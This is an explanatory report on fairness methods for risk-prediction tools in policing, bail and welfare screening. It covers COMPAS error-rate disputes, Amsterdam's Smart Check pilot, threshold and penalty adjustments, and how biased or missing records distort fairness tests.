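Reweighting can fail when wrong labels and missing records offset each other. Suppose 60 of the 240 people in one group offend, and another group, whose records are accurate, has the same offending rate of 25%. Police identify only 30 of the first group's 60 offenders, and the other 30 are labelled as non-offenders. The file also omits 120 of the group's 180 real non-offenders, because police never stopped them. Of the 120 people left in the file, 30 are labelled as offenders, which is again 25%. Both groups appear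 to offend at the same rate, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the first group's real offenders have the wrong label. Even if the features identified offenders perfectly, a model that flagged nobody in this group would be as accurate, measured against these labels, as one that flagged exactly the real offenders.

The theorem requires one group's data to be correct, and this is the requirement that crime records are furthest from meeting. In every district of Bogotá, for instance, at most a third of victims reported the crime. If police record fewer than half of the offenders in each group, even someone certain to offend has less than a 50% chance of being recorded as an offender. The model that makes the fewest errors on the records therefore flags nobody. It also satisfies equal opportunity, because its true positive rate is zero in both groups. Developers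 can avoid this useless result by ranking people by risk, but Blum and Stangl's guarantee does not cover rankings.

The theorem also assumes equal base rates. Blum and Stangl accept that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but cite evidence that some crimes occur at similar rates across groups despite very different arrest rates. Drug offences may meet this condition, but they are less likely to meet the condition that damage is random within a group, since police are more likely to catch people who deal in the street or whom they already know.

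*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the most accurate model in the class is fair and robust on the true data. This relaxes Blum and Stangl's simplified account of how labels arise. But a police force would still need to know something about the true data to tell whether the most accurate model is fair on it.

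### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on live cases in 2023, although its records concerned welfare, not crime. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to choose which applications for social assistance its investigators should examine. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, so wrongly flagging an applicant could do harm even if they eventually received the money. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

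The training data for Amsterdam's welfare fraud model had some of the same faults as police records. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

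The city measured bias by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It ran the model on recent applications and had experts recheck the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The difference was larger between non-Western and Western nationalities.

To correct this, the city gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. Reweighing does the same with the recorded offenders of B and A, giving less weight to those in the group with more positive labels. The correction worked in testing. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's online Algorithm Register, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive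 characteristics. The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications.

| Comparison | Before reweighting | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Western applicants wrongly flagged almost twice as often as Western ones | Almost equal | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch ones |
| Sex | Men wrongly flagged 14% more often than women | Bias against men remained | Women wrongly flagged 22% more often than men |

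Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model had already flagged full-time parents more often than others, and reweighting by nationality also widened that gap in testing. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the data by nationality would not guarantee fairness for smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

The pilot model also flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports attributes this to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, because a far smaller share of them needed investigation than of the training cases. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain. Weights that balance one set of applications may not balance the next, and the reversal may also have been partly due to chance because there were so few applications.

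Accounts of the pilot differ on how well the model performed. openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at identifying cases that warranted one. Neither comparison is reliable because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no parallel decisions to compare it with. The city also could not reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the analysis.

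Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted about another year to test and refine it, but the city council backed the decision the following April. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

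## Equalising error rates between groups

Amsterdam reweighted its training data. A developer can instead adjust the model, or the score at which officials act, until the model's errors are equally common in every group. Much of the debate over whether this is fair began with COMPAS.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County with their arrests over the next two years. It treats a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of re-arrest.

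| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share re-arrested (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Share flagged among those not re-arrested (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Share flagged among those re-arrested (true positive rate) | 1,369 of 1,901 (72%) | 505 of 966 (52%) |
| Share re-arrested among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

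Angwin and colleagues based their charge of bias on error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. After allowing for previous crimes, age, sex and later re-arrest, the journalists found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

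Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the right test was the positive predictive value. The figures on that measure, 63% and 59%, are close. The individual scores were also roughly calibrated. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 were re-arrested, compared with 60% of white defendants with that score.

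### Why the two tests conflict

Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when the groups' base rates differ, equal predictive values lead to the gap in error rates.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Police re-arrest pN of them, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

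FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

A hypothetical tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group the base rate is 0.5, so the tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who are re-arrested. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so the tool also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who are not re-arrested, a false positive rate of 40%. In the other group the base rate is 0.3, so the tool correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who are re-arrested and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who are not, a false positive rate of 17%. This gap arises even though nobody designed the tool to treat the groups differently, and no adjustment can close it without changing the PPV or the TPR in at least one group.

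Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept its positive predictive value at 59% for both groups, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one would make the tool miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to be re-arrested, up from 28%. A developer could instead equalise both kinds of error and let the predictive values differ. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white ones, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a Black defendant. Chouldechova suggests that this may sometimes be the best choice.

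The reason is that errors have consequences for sentences. If courts add a fixed penalty for everyone flagged, the average difference between Black and white defendants who would not be re-arrested is:

difference in penalty = added penalty × difference in false positive rates

With COMPAS's error rates and an added penalty of 12 months, Black defendants in this position would serve 2.6 months longer on average than white ones.

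Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are not simply high or low. They set three conditions:

- Within each group, a score of 30% means that 30% of the people with that score are re-arrested.
- The average score of people who are re-arrested is the same in both groups.
- The average score of people who are not re-arrested is the same in both groups.

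Their theorem is that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. A few lines of algebra show why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Writing x for the average score of people who are re-arrested and y for everyone else's, this means that p = px + (1 − p)y, or:

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If p differs between the groups but x and y do not, the equation can hold for both groups only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means prediction is perfect. When base rates are equal, a developer can meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score is useless for deciding whom to release. Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately helps little, because that still takes nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

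Two groups with the same base rate can have equal error rates under a single cut-off, but they do not always. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of two populations with the same average risk, one of which has more people at high risk. The cut-off produces a higher false positive rate in that population.

### How much of the conflict comes from the records

In Broward County, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the theorem applies to any tool that predicts re-arrest there. It may not apply to tools that predict reoffending, because enforcement could have produced the gap, as in districts A and B. If both groups reoffended equally often, police would need to catch Black reoffenders only 1.3 times as often as white ones to produce the whole gap.

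Police miss enough offenders for this to be possible. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015, when police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, and warns that differences between groups in how likely offenders are to be caught could make tests of fairness misleading. But for robbery and assault, the arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues found suggest that the true gap in base rates may be wider than the recorded one. A court choosing between equal error rates and equal predictive values therefore doesn't know how much of the conflict between them would remain if every crime were recorded.

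### Separate thresholds

The usual way to equalise error rates is to use a different cut-off for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to do this without retraining the model, using only the scores, the recorded outcomes and each person's group.

For each group, the developer works out the true and false positive rates that every threshold would produce, and plots them as a curve. To get equal true positive rates, the developer picks the point on each curve with the chosen rate. Equalised odds is harder because both rates have to match. If the curves cross, the developer can choose a point where they do, as *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) describes. Otherwise, the developer has to worsen the decisions for the group whose outcomes the model predicts better, by randomly choosing which threshold applies to some of its members.

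An invented example shows what equalising false positive rates involves. A model gives each person in groups E and F either a 20% or a 60% chance of re-arrest, and these chances are accurate. A court detains anyone whose chance is above 50%.

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% chance | 500 | 200 |
| People with a 20% chance | 500 | 800 |
| People who would not be re-arrested | 600 | 720 |
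| People wrongly detained | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

The court could raise F's rate to 33% by also detaining a quarter of its low-risk members, or 200 more people, 160 of whom would not have been re-arrested. Or it could lower E's rate to 11% by releasing two-thirds of its high-risk members, about 333 people, of whom 200 would be re-arrested. It could also combine the two, but any of these options would treat some people differently from others with the same risk.

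Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds gives developers a reason to improve their models. Under this rule, a model can be no more accurate for the majority than for the group it predicts worst, so poor data about minorities makes the model less useful to the organisation using it. To benefit from better predictions, the organisation has to collect better information about everyone.

A system with separate thresholds also has to use each defendant's race when it makes the decision. In the United States, this exposes it to the same strict scrutiny as other racial corrections to risk scores.

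### A penalty during training in Indianapolis

Developers can instead train a model both to fit the data well and to treat groups similarly, by adding a penalty for differences in treatment. Mohler, Raje and colleagues tried this in 2018 on a place-based tool much like PredPol's, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*. Two of them, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol and sat on its board.

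Their penalty equalises the amount of patrol each group receives rather than the errors, which makes it a form of demographic parity. Training normally maximises L, a measure of how well the model fits past crimes. Mohler and colleagues maximised this instead:

L − χF, where F = Σ(pₘ − pₙ)²

Here pₘ is the share of group m's residents who live in a hotspot on an average day, and the sum covers every pair of groups. F is zero when Black, Hispanic and white residents are equally likely to live in a hotspot. The number χ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for equality. PredPol's product did not use the racial make-up of each area, but the researchers added it to the model so that training could move patrols from one group's neighbourhoods to another's.

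Researchers trained a predictive model on Indianapolis crime records from 2012, then had it choose 50 squares, each 300 metres across, for every day of 2013. They did this separately for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and motor vehicle theft. They measured accuracy by dividing the share of crime in the chosen squares by those squares' share of the city's area, so squares picked at random would score 1.

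| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol per Black resident, compared with white residents | 1.5 to 2.5 times as much | About equal for robbery and vehicle theft, 20% to 35% more for assault and burglary |
| Patrol per Hispanic resident, compared with white residents | 2 to 4 times as much | About equal for robbery and vehicle theft, 20% to 35% more for assault and burglary |
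| Accuracy index | 30% to 250% higher than with the penalty | From 6 to over 15 |

The penalty nearly removed the disparity but greatly reduced measured accuracy. The penalised model still did far better than chance. Mohler and colleagues add that it may have been more accurate than human analysts, who scored below 3 in earlier research, although scores from different studies are only loosely comparable.

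Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on why the records show more crime in minority neighbourhoods. Mohler and colleagues explain that if biased arrests inflated the records, the ordinary model's advantage in accuracy is smaller than it appears, and the penalty removes bias. If more residents there really are victims of crime, the penalty takes police away from people who need them. The researchers did not try to find out which was true in Indianapolis. For burglary and vehicle theft, unequal reporting by victims is a more likely source of error than biased arrests.

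PredPol did not adopt the change. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup and Gizmodo in 2021 that the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". This is a good reason if the records reflect who the victims are, which the researchers had left open. MacDonald also said the company had not given the study to its police clients because it was academic work done independently of PredPol. Those clients therefore did not learn from the company that its founders had measured a disparity and found a way to reduce it.

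Robert Cheetham, who created the rival system HunchLab, told The Markup that his company had tried a simpler approach, which was to even out the number of predictions each neighbourhood received. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, expected that any method that matched patrols exactly to the residential population would greatly reduce efficiency. He proposed that police departments set the more modest goal of showing that a new patrol strategy won't make existing racial disparities worse.

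### The case against equal error rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. In the example of groups E and F, the court applied the same 50% rule to everyone and the predictions were accurate, yet the false positive rate was 33% for E and 11% for F. The rates differed only because E had more high-risk members. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. Finding out whether a court holds two groups to the same standard requires looking at people close to the threshold, but a false positive rate averages over everyone above it, including people far above it.

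Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the harm that equalising error rates would cause in Broward County. They trained a new model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, using the records of 3,377 defendants, and assumed that courts would detain 30% of them. A single threshold, which detained the riskiest 30% regardless of race, produced false positive rates of 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white ones. The least harmful way to equalise the rates was to set a separate threshold for each race. Under those thresholds, 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released, and released defendants committed an estimated 7% more violent crime.

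Corbett-Davies and Goel say that equalising false positive rates can harm both groups. If society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, the best single threshold for detention is a 25% risk. Equalising the rates would require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its explanation requires this order.) Courts would then detain some white defendants with risks below 25% and release some Black defendants with risks above it. Most violent crime involves people who know each other, so Black communities would suffer much of the harm from those releases.

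They also dispute Hardt and colleagues' claim that equalising error rates creates an incentive to collect better data. In the Broward data, the scores predicted re-arrest slightly better for Black defendants (an AUC of 0.76) than for white defendants (0.75), even though Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. Collecting better data on Black defendants would not necessarily close that gap, but discarding data could. When the researchers averaged the scores of high-risk and low-risk Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal only after the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

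Heavier policing can also make the false positive rate look better. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors starting to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black people. The new defendants are unlikely to commit violence, so courts release them. This adds Black defendants who would not reoffend, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls even though courts detain the same people as before. By the figures in ProPublica's table, arresting about 1,640 more low-risk Black people would bring the Black false positive rate down from 45% to the white rate of 23%, if none of them were flagged or arrested again.

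Northpointe's test is also inadequate, because a discriminatory system can pass it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In each racial group 20% of people reoffend, and the threshold for detention is 30%. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, but the official detains only Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore want developers to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using all relevant information, and then apply one threshold. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports this emphasis on accuracy by proving that, on well-behaved data, more accurate models depart less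 from the ideal of a single threshold applied to true risk.

### Replies to the critique

The strongest reply is that the labels record arrests rather than offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's objection that a measured loss of accuracy may not be real therefore applies to the 7% increase in violent crime, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculated from arrests. A single threshold for the risk of arrest may also treat people with the same risk of offending differently. A resident of district B has twice the recorded risk of a resident of A who offends just as often, so a court would have to set B's threshold twice as high to hold both to the same standard of behaviour.

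This supports using separate thresholds for A and B, but not necessarily the ones that equalise error rates. The right thresholds depend on each group's recording rate, so thresholds chosen to equalise recorded false positives would be the right ones only by chance.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrests can be a biased label and, like many other researchers, suggest predicting arrests for violence instead. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were re-arrested for violence, which they take as a sign of a real difference. Their critique is therefore more persuasive for a tool that predicts violence than for one that predicts any new arrest, as COMPAS's general recidivism score does.

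People can also defend separate thresholds without disputing the data. Corbett-Davies and Goel, citing the legal scholar Aziz Huq, raise the possibility that detaining a Black defendant does more social harm than detaining a white one. A court that accepted this would have grounds to require a higher risk before detaining Black defendants, even if its predictions were perfect. *Reprogramming Fairness* proposes using equalised odds in sentencing algorithms, an idea modelled on affirmative action in university admissions. That precedent is much weaker in the United States since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions.

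### Allowing a limited difference

Some researchers would settle for error rates that are close. Wu and colleagues, in the 2025 revision of their paper, propose choosing the model that minimises the total cost of errors, as long as false negative rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses) stay within a set distance of each other:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(α FNᵢ + β FPᵢ), subject to |FNᵢ − FNⱼ| ≤ ε

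Wᵢ is group i's share of the population, FNᵢ and FPᵢ are its false negative and false positive rates, and ε is the largest difference allowed. α and β are the weights given to missing an offender and to wrongly flagging someone. These weights have to be chosen openly. Wu and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a court that detains people based on a score is making that choice anyway. They also argue that allowing a small difference between groups makes a workable model easier to find and can improve its accuracy. For example, they suggest keeping predicted recidivism rates within 5 percent of each other across racial groups.

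Limiting the gap in false negative rates between groups to five percentage points would still require a large change to COMPAS, whose rates were 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. It would also leave the gap in false positive rates, ProPublica's main complaint, unrestricted. A developer could limit that gap too, but each extra condition leaves fewer models to choose from.

Tolerances are harder to apply when groups are defined by several traits at once. Wu and colleagues note that a survey might offer six options for religion, seven for race and 20 for country of origin, which makes 840 combinations. If ProPublica's 7,214 defendants were spread evenly across them, each combination would contain about nine people, of whom about four were re-arrested. Wrongly rating one more of those four as low risk would raise the false negative rate by 25 points, so whether a group met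 a five-point limit would depend mostly on chance. A developer can enforce the limit reliably only for large groups, and has to decide which groups to protect.

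## Bias that remains after a model passes a fairness test

Developers equalise a tool's error rates across groups using the people in the data and their recorded outcomes. Officials then use the tool on other people, whose real behaviour nobody has fully recorded. The tool can therefore pass its fairness test and still treat groups unequally in use, a problem called *residual unfairness*. It can come from selection bias in who enters the data or label bias in their recorded outcomes.

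### The people missing from the data

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, analyzed how selection bias affects a fairness adjustment. They distinguish the people in the data from the *target population*, everyone to whom officials will apply the tool. In policing, the data might cover pedestrians whom officers stopped, while the target population is everyone in the city.

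Suppose a city has 1,000 innocent white residents and 1,000 innocent Black residents. In each group, 200 people look suspicious by some recorded standard, such as wearing a bulky coat late at night. Among the people who don't look suspicious, police stop many Black residents but few white residents.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent residents who look suspicious | 200 | 200 |
| Number of them whom police stop | 80 | 160 |
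| Other innocent residents | 800 | 800 |
| Number of them whom police stop | 20 | 240 |
| Share of innocent people in the stop records who look suspicious | 80% | 40% |

A tool that flags everyone who looks suspicious would flag 20% of a city's innocent residents, both Black and white. But in the stop records, it flags 80% of innocent white people and 40% of innocent Black people, so it seems biased against white people. A developer could equalise the rates at 40% by flagging only a random half of the suspicious-looking white people. Across the city, the adjusted tool would then flag 20% of innocent Black residents but only 10% of innocent white residents.

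Kallus and Zhou call the cause of this remaining bias *disparate benefit of the doubt*. Police assumed white people were innocent unless they looked suspicious, but gave Black people this benefit less often. The innocent white people in the records therefore looked more suspicious than innocent white people in general. Testing the tool on these records makes it appear harsher on white people than it is, so the developer overcompensates in their favor.

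The same argument can be put in symbols. The tool scores each person's probability of innocence and flags anyone in group g whose score is at or below a threshold θ. Let F_g^Z(θ) be the share of the group's innocent members in the data whom that threshold flags, and F_g^T(θ) the share in the target population. The amount by which the data overstate the error is:

Δ_g(θ) = F_g^Z(θ) − F_g^T(θ)

If the developer has chosen thresholds θ_a and θ_b that give groups a and b equal error rates in the data, those two rates cancel, which leaves:

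F_b^T(θ_b) − F_a^T(θ_a) = Δ_a(θ_a) − Δ_b(θ_b)

The left side is the residual unfairness towards group b. In the example, group b is Black residents. The left side is 20% minus 10%, and the right side is 30 points minus 20 points, so both equal 10 points.

Kallus and Zhou's main proposition applies when Δ_a is never negative, Δ_b is never positive and at least one of them is not always zero. No tool adjusted on the data can then favour group b, and at least one will leave it worse off. This condition is demanding because it requires the innocent members of b whom police stop to look less suspicious than b's innocent members in general, while officers looking for weapons will usually stop the more suspicious-looking people in every group. A second version therefore requires only that Δ_a(θ) exceed Δ_b(θ′) for every pair of thresholds within some range. Any adjusted tool whose two thresholds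 fall in that range will wrongly flag innocent members of b more often than innocent members of a. The example meets this weaker condition.

Police can stop one group more often without causing this bias, as long as they choose people at random within each group. If they stopped 10% of white residents and 40% of Black residents at random, the innocent people recorded from each group would resemble those in the city, so equal error rates would carry over. Blum and Stangl's more favourable theorem also assumes that the damage to the data is random within a group. The way people are selected can also determine which group a model disadvantages. In a test on credit-card records, Kallus and Zhou left out the applicants with the lowest incomes, and the adjusted models disadvantaged younger people. When they left out those with the lowest income per dependant, the models disadvantaged older people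 instead.

The way people are selected into the data can affect a model's calibration less than its error rates. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), a model that estimates risk as well as its features allow can remain correct for every group in the full population, even if selection depended on those features and on group membership. This requires that people with the same features have the same risk whatever their group. A 30% estimate then still corresponds to a 30% risk, but the model's average performance will generally change. Its false positive rate, for example, depends on how many people have each score, which selection changes.

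### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou tested their theory on New York's stop, question and frisk programme. Police stopped about 600,000 people under it in 2011, and around 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. The researchers trained a model on stops of people suspected of illegally carrying a weapon, to predict whether a search would find one. Its inputs included the precinct, the person's sex and the officer's recorded reasons for suspicion. They imagined that police would use the model to choose whom to stop and search.

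They then adjusted the model in two ways, using separate thresholds for each racial group. One equalised the share of innocent people flagged in each group. The other, equalised odds, also equalised the share of weapon carriers missed. Finally, they used 2010 survey data on the racial make-up of each precinct to estimate how each version would perform on the city's population.

| | Innocent people flagged, first adjustment | Innocent people flagged, equalised odds | Weapon carriers missed, equalised odds |
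|---|---|---|---|
| Every group, among people stopped | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Both versions pass the test on the stop records. But in the city as a whole, the first would flag innocent white Hispanic residents almost twice as often as innocent white residents. Equalised odds narrows the gaps but doesn't close them, and it misses white weapon carriers more often than those in any other group.

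The citywide percentages are rough. To calculate them, Kallus and Zhou assumed that people stopped in a precinct resemble other residents of the same race there in every other way, including the reasons for suspicion. That is hard to accept, because officers stop people for those reasons. The estimates also depend on population figures, which Knox and colleagues distrust as a measure of whom police encounter. The study does show that correcting the mix of races and precincts alone reopened gaps that the adjustment had closed. A fuller correction could make those gaps larger or smaller.

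### Reweighting the records to match the city

Kallus and Zhou's remedy is to measure error rates on weighted records. Each record gets a weight proportional to:

P(in the target population | x, a) ÷ P(in the data | x, a)

Here x is the person's recorded circumstances and a is their group. In the invented city, each suspicious-looking white person in the stop records would count as 2.5 people (200 ÷ 80), and each other white person as 40 (800 ÷ 20). The corresponding weights for Black people would be 1.25 and 3.33. The weighted records then contain 200 suspicious-looking people and 800 others in each group, so the developer can see that the original tool has a false positive rate of 20% for both groups and needs no adjustment.

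This method needs information about people who are missing from the training data, whereas Kamiran and Calders's reweighing does not. A lender that keeps every application, including rejected ones, can estimate what it needs from its own files. Police keep no file on people they don't stop, so they need a separate sample of the target population that records each person's race and all the other circumstances that affect who gets stopped. A census can supply race and address, but not circumstances such as whether someone was wearing a bulky coat.

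Large weights also make the results unstable. In the example, 20 stops represent 800 white residents, so a few unusual stops could change the measured error rate considerably. Kallus and Zhou capped their weights at 10, which limits this risk but leaves part of the distortion uncorrected.

Even with a perfect benchmark, the method requires outcomes to be *missing at random*. Among people with the same race and recorded circumstances, those whom police stopped must be no more likely to carry a weapon than those they didn't stop. This condition fails when officers act on something they don't record. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) relaxes the condition. The analyst specifies how far outcomes could differ between selected and unselected people with the same record, and gets a range for the model's performance instead of a single figure.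 *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes, then measures fairness on the completed data. The accuracy of that measurement depends on how well the second model predicts outcomes that nobody saw.

Analysts can sometimes reach a firm conclusion without knowing why outcomes are missing. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study tools such as those used in bail decisions, where a court learns how defendants behave only if it releases them. They test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the existing tool one of the best available compromises between accuracy for each group and fairness. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. This result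 could matter in court, since some discrimination claims depend on whether a less harmful alternative existed. The guarantee applies when fairness means flagging equal shares of each group, which can be measured without outcomes. It doesn't extend to equal error rates, and Liu and colleagues have yet to publish an application to real data.

### When police bias makes a model more lenient

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) studied the same New York programme and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They showed that the more biased officers are against a group when choosing whom to search, the more a model trained on the search results can favour that group.

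In a hypothetical example, police encounter 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people whose recorded details are identical. Half of each group behave nervously, which officers notice but don't write down. Of the nervous people, 30% carry contraband, compared with 10% of the rest, so the true rate is 20% in both groups. Officers search only the nervous white people but search every Black person. They find contraband on 30% of the white people they search and 20% of the Black people. A model trained on these searches will rate white people as the higher risk.

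The result changes if the developer keeps everyone in the data and counts people whom police didn't search as carrying nothing. The records then show contraband on 15% of white people and 20% of Black people, and the model inherits the officers' bias. The model also inherits that bias if it is trained to predict whom officers will search.

To test this, Rambachan and Roth used searches recorded between 2008 and 2013. They created datasets by removing some searches, so that the share involving African Americans ranged from 80% to 95%. As the share rose, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while the other two models placed more.

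Kallus and Zhou gave their model the reasons for suspicion that officers had recorded on the form, and assumed that nothing unrecorded mattered. Rambachan and Roth used the same form but hid those reasons from their model, to represent what officers see but don't record, and they made no fairness adjustment. Knox and colleagues argue that much of an officer's suspicion goes unrecorded, which favours the second approach for data on searches. Re-arrest data, however, resemble the version in which unsearched people count as innocent, because a person who reoffends without getting caught is recorded as not reoffending. Rambachan and Roth's reversal does not apply to such errors.

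### Equal errors that look unequal

Label bias can make a fair tool fail a fairness test. Suppose groups G and H each contain 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group reoffend. Police catch 50% of the reoffenders in G and 80% of those in H. A tool flags 60% of reoffenders in both groups, whether or not police catch them, and 20% of everyone else. Its true false positive rate is therefore 20% in both groups. But crime records count uncaught reoffenders as people who did not reoffend, so the measured rate is about 24% in G and 22% in H, and the tool fails a test that requires equal rates.

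| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders whom police catch | 100 | 160 |
| Reoffenders whom police miss | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged among the 800 who do not reoffend | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged among reoffenders whom police miss | 60 | 24 |
| False positives according to the records | 220 of 900 | 184 of 840 |
| Measured false positive rate | 24.4% | 21.9% |
| True false positive rate | 20% | 20% |

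The records list uncaught reoffenders as people who did not reoffend, so when the model correctly flags one of them, the flag looks like a mistake. Group G has more uncaught reoffenders and therefore more of these apparent mistakes.

A developer who trusts the records will make the tool flag fewer people in G. Cancelling about one in ten of G's flags at random would lower G's measured rate to 21.9% and its true rate to 17.9%, while H's true rate stayed at 20%. The tool would pass the test, but it would flag innocent people more often in H, the group whose offenders police catch more often. Flagging extra people in H instead would also equalise the measured rates, but it would raise H's true rate to 22.6%.

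The positive predictive value is even more misleading, because 43% of flagged people reoffend in both groups, but the records show 21% in G and 34% in H. The true positive rate is measured correctly at 60%, because in this example police are equally likely to catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders. The measured rate would be wrong if police watched people with long records more closely and the tool also flagged them more often.

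### How much label bias overturns a finding

A developer usually doesn't know how many reoffenders police missed. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) therefore calculates how many it would take to change the result of a fairness test. The paper calls these people "hidden recidivists" and uses α for their share of a group. For simplicity, it assumes that every re-arrest reflects a real offence and that only white defendants include hidden recidivists. In effect, α is the extra share of white reoffending that police miss.

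The true false positive rate depends on how many hidden recidivists the tool flagged. If p₀₁ is the share of the group that the tool flagged and police did not re-arrest, and p₀₀ is the share with neither a flag nor a re-arrest, then:

(p₀₁ − α) ÷ (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ p₀₁ ÷ (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

The rate is lowest if the tool flagged all the hidden recidivists and highest if it flagged none of them. Similar formulas cover the other measures.

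Fogliato and colleagues used this method to ask whether COMPAS's racial disparities would disappear if white and Black defendants really reoffended at the same rate. That requires α to be 12%, or about 294 of the 2,454 white defendants in ProPublica's data. Applied to ProPublica's counts, their formulas give these ranges:

| | Black defendants, measured | White defendants, measured | White defendants, possible true values |
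|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
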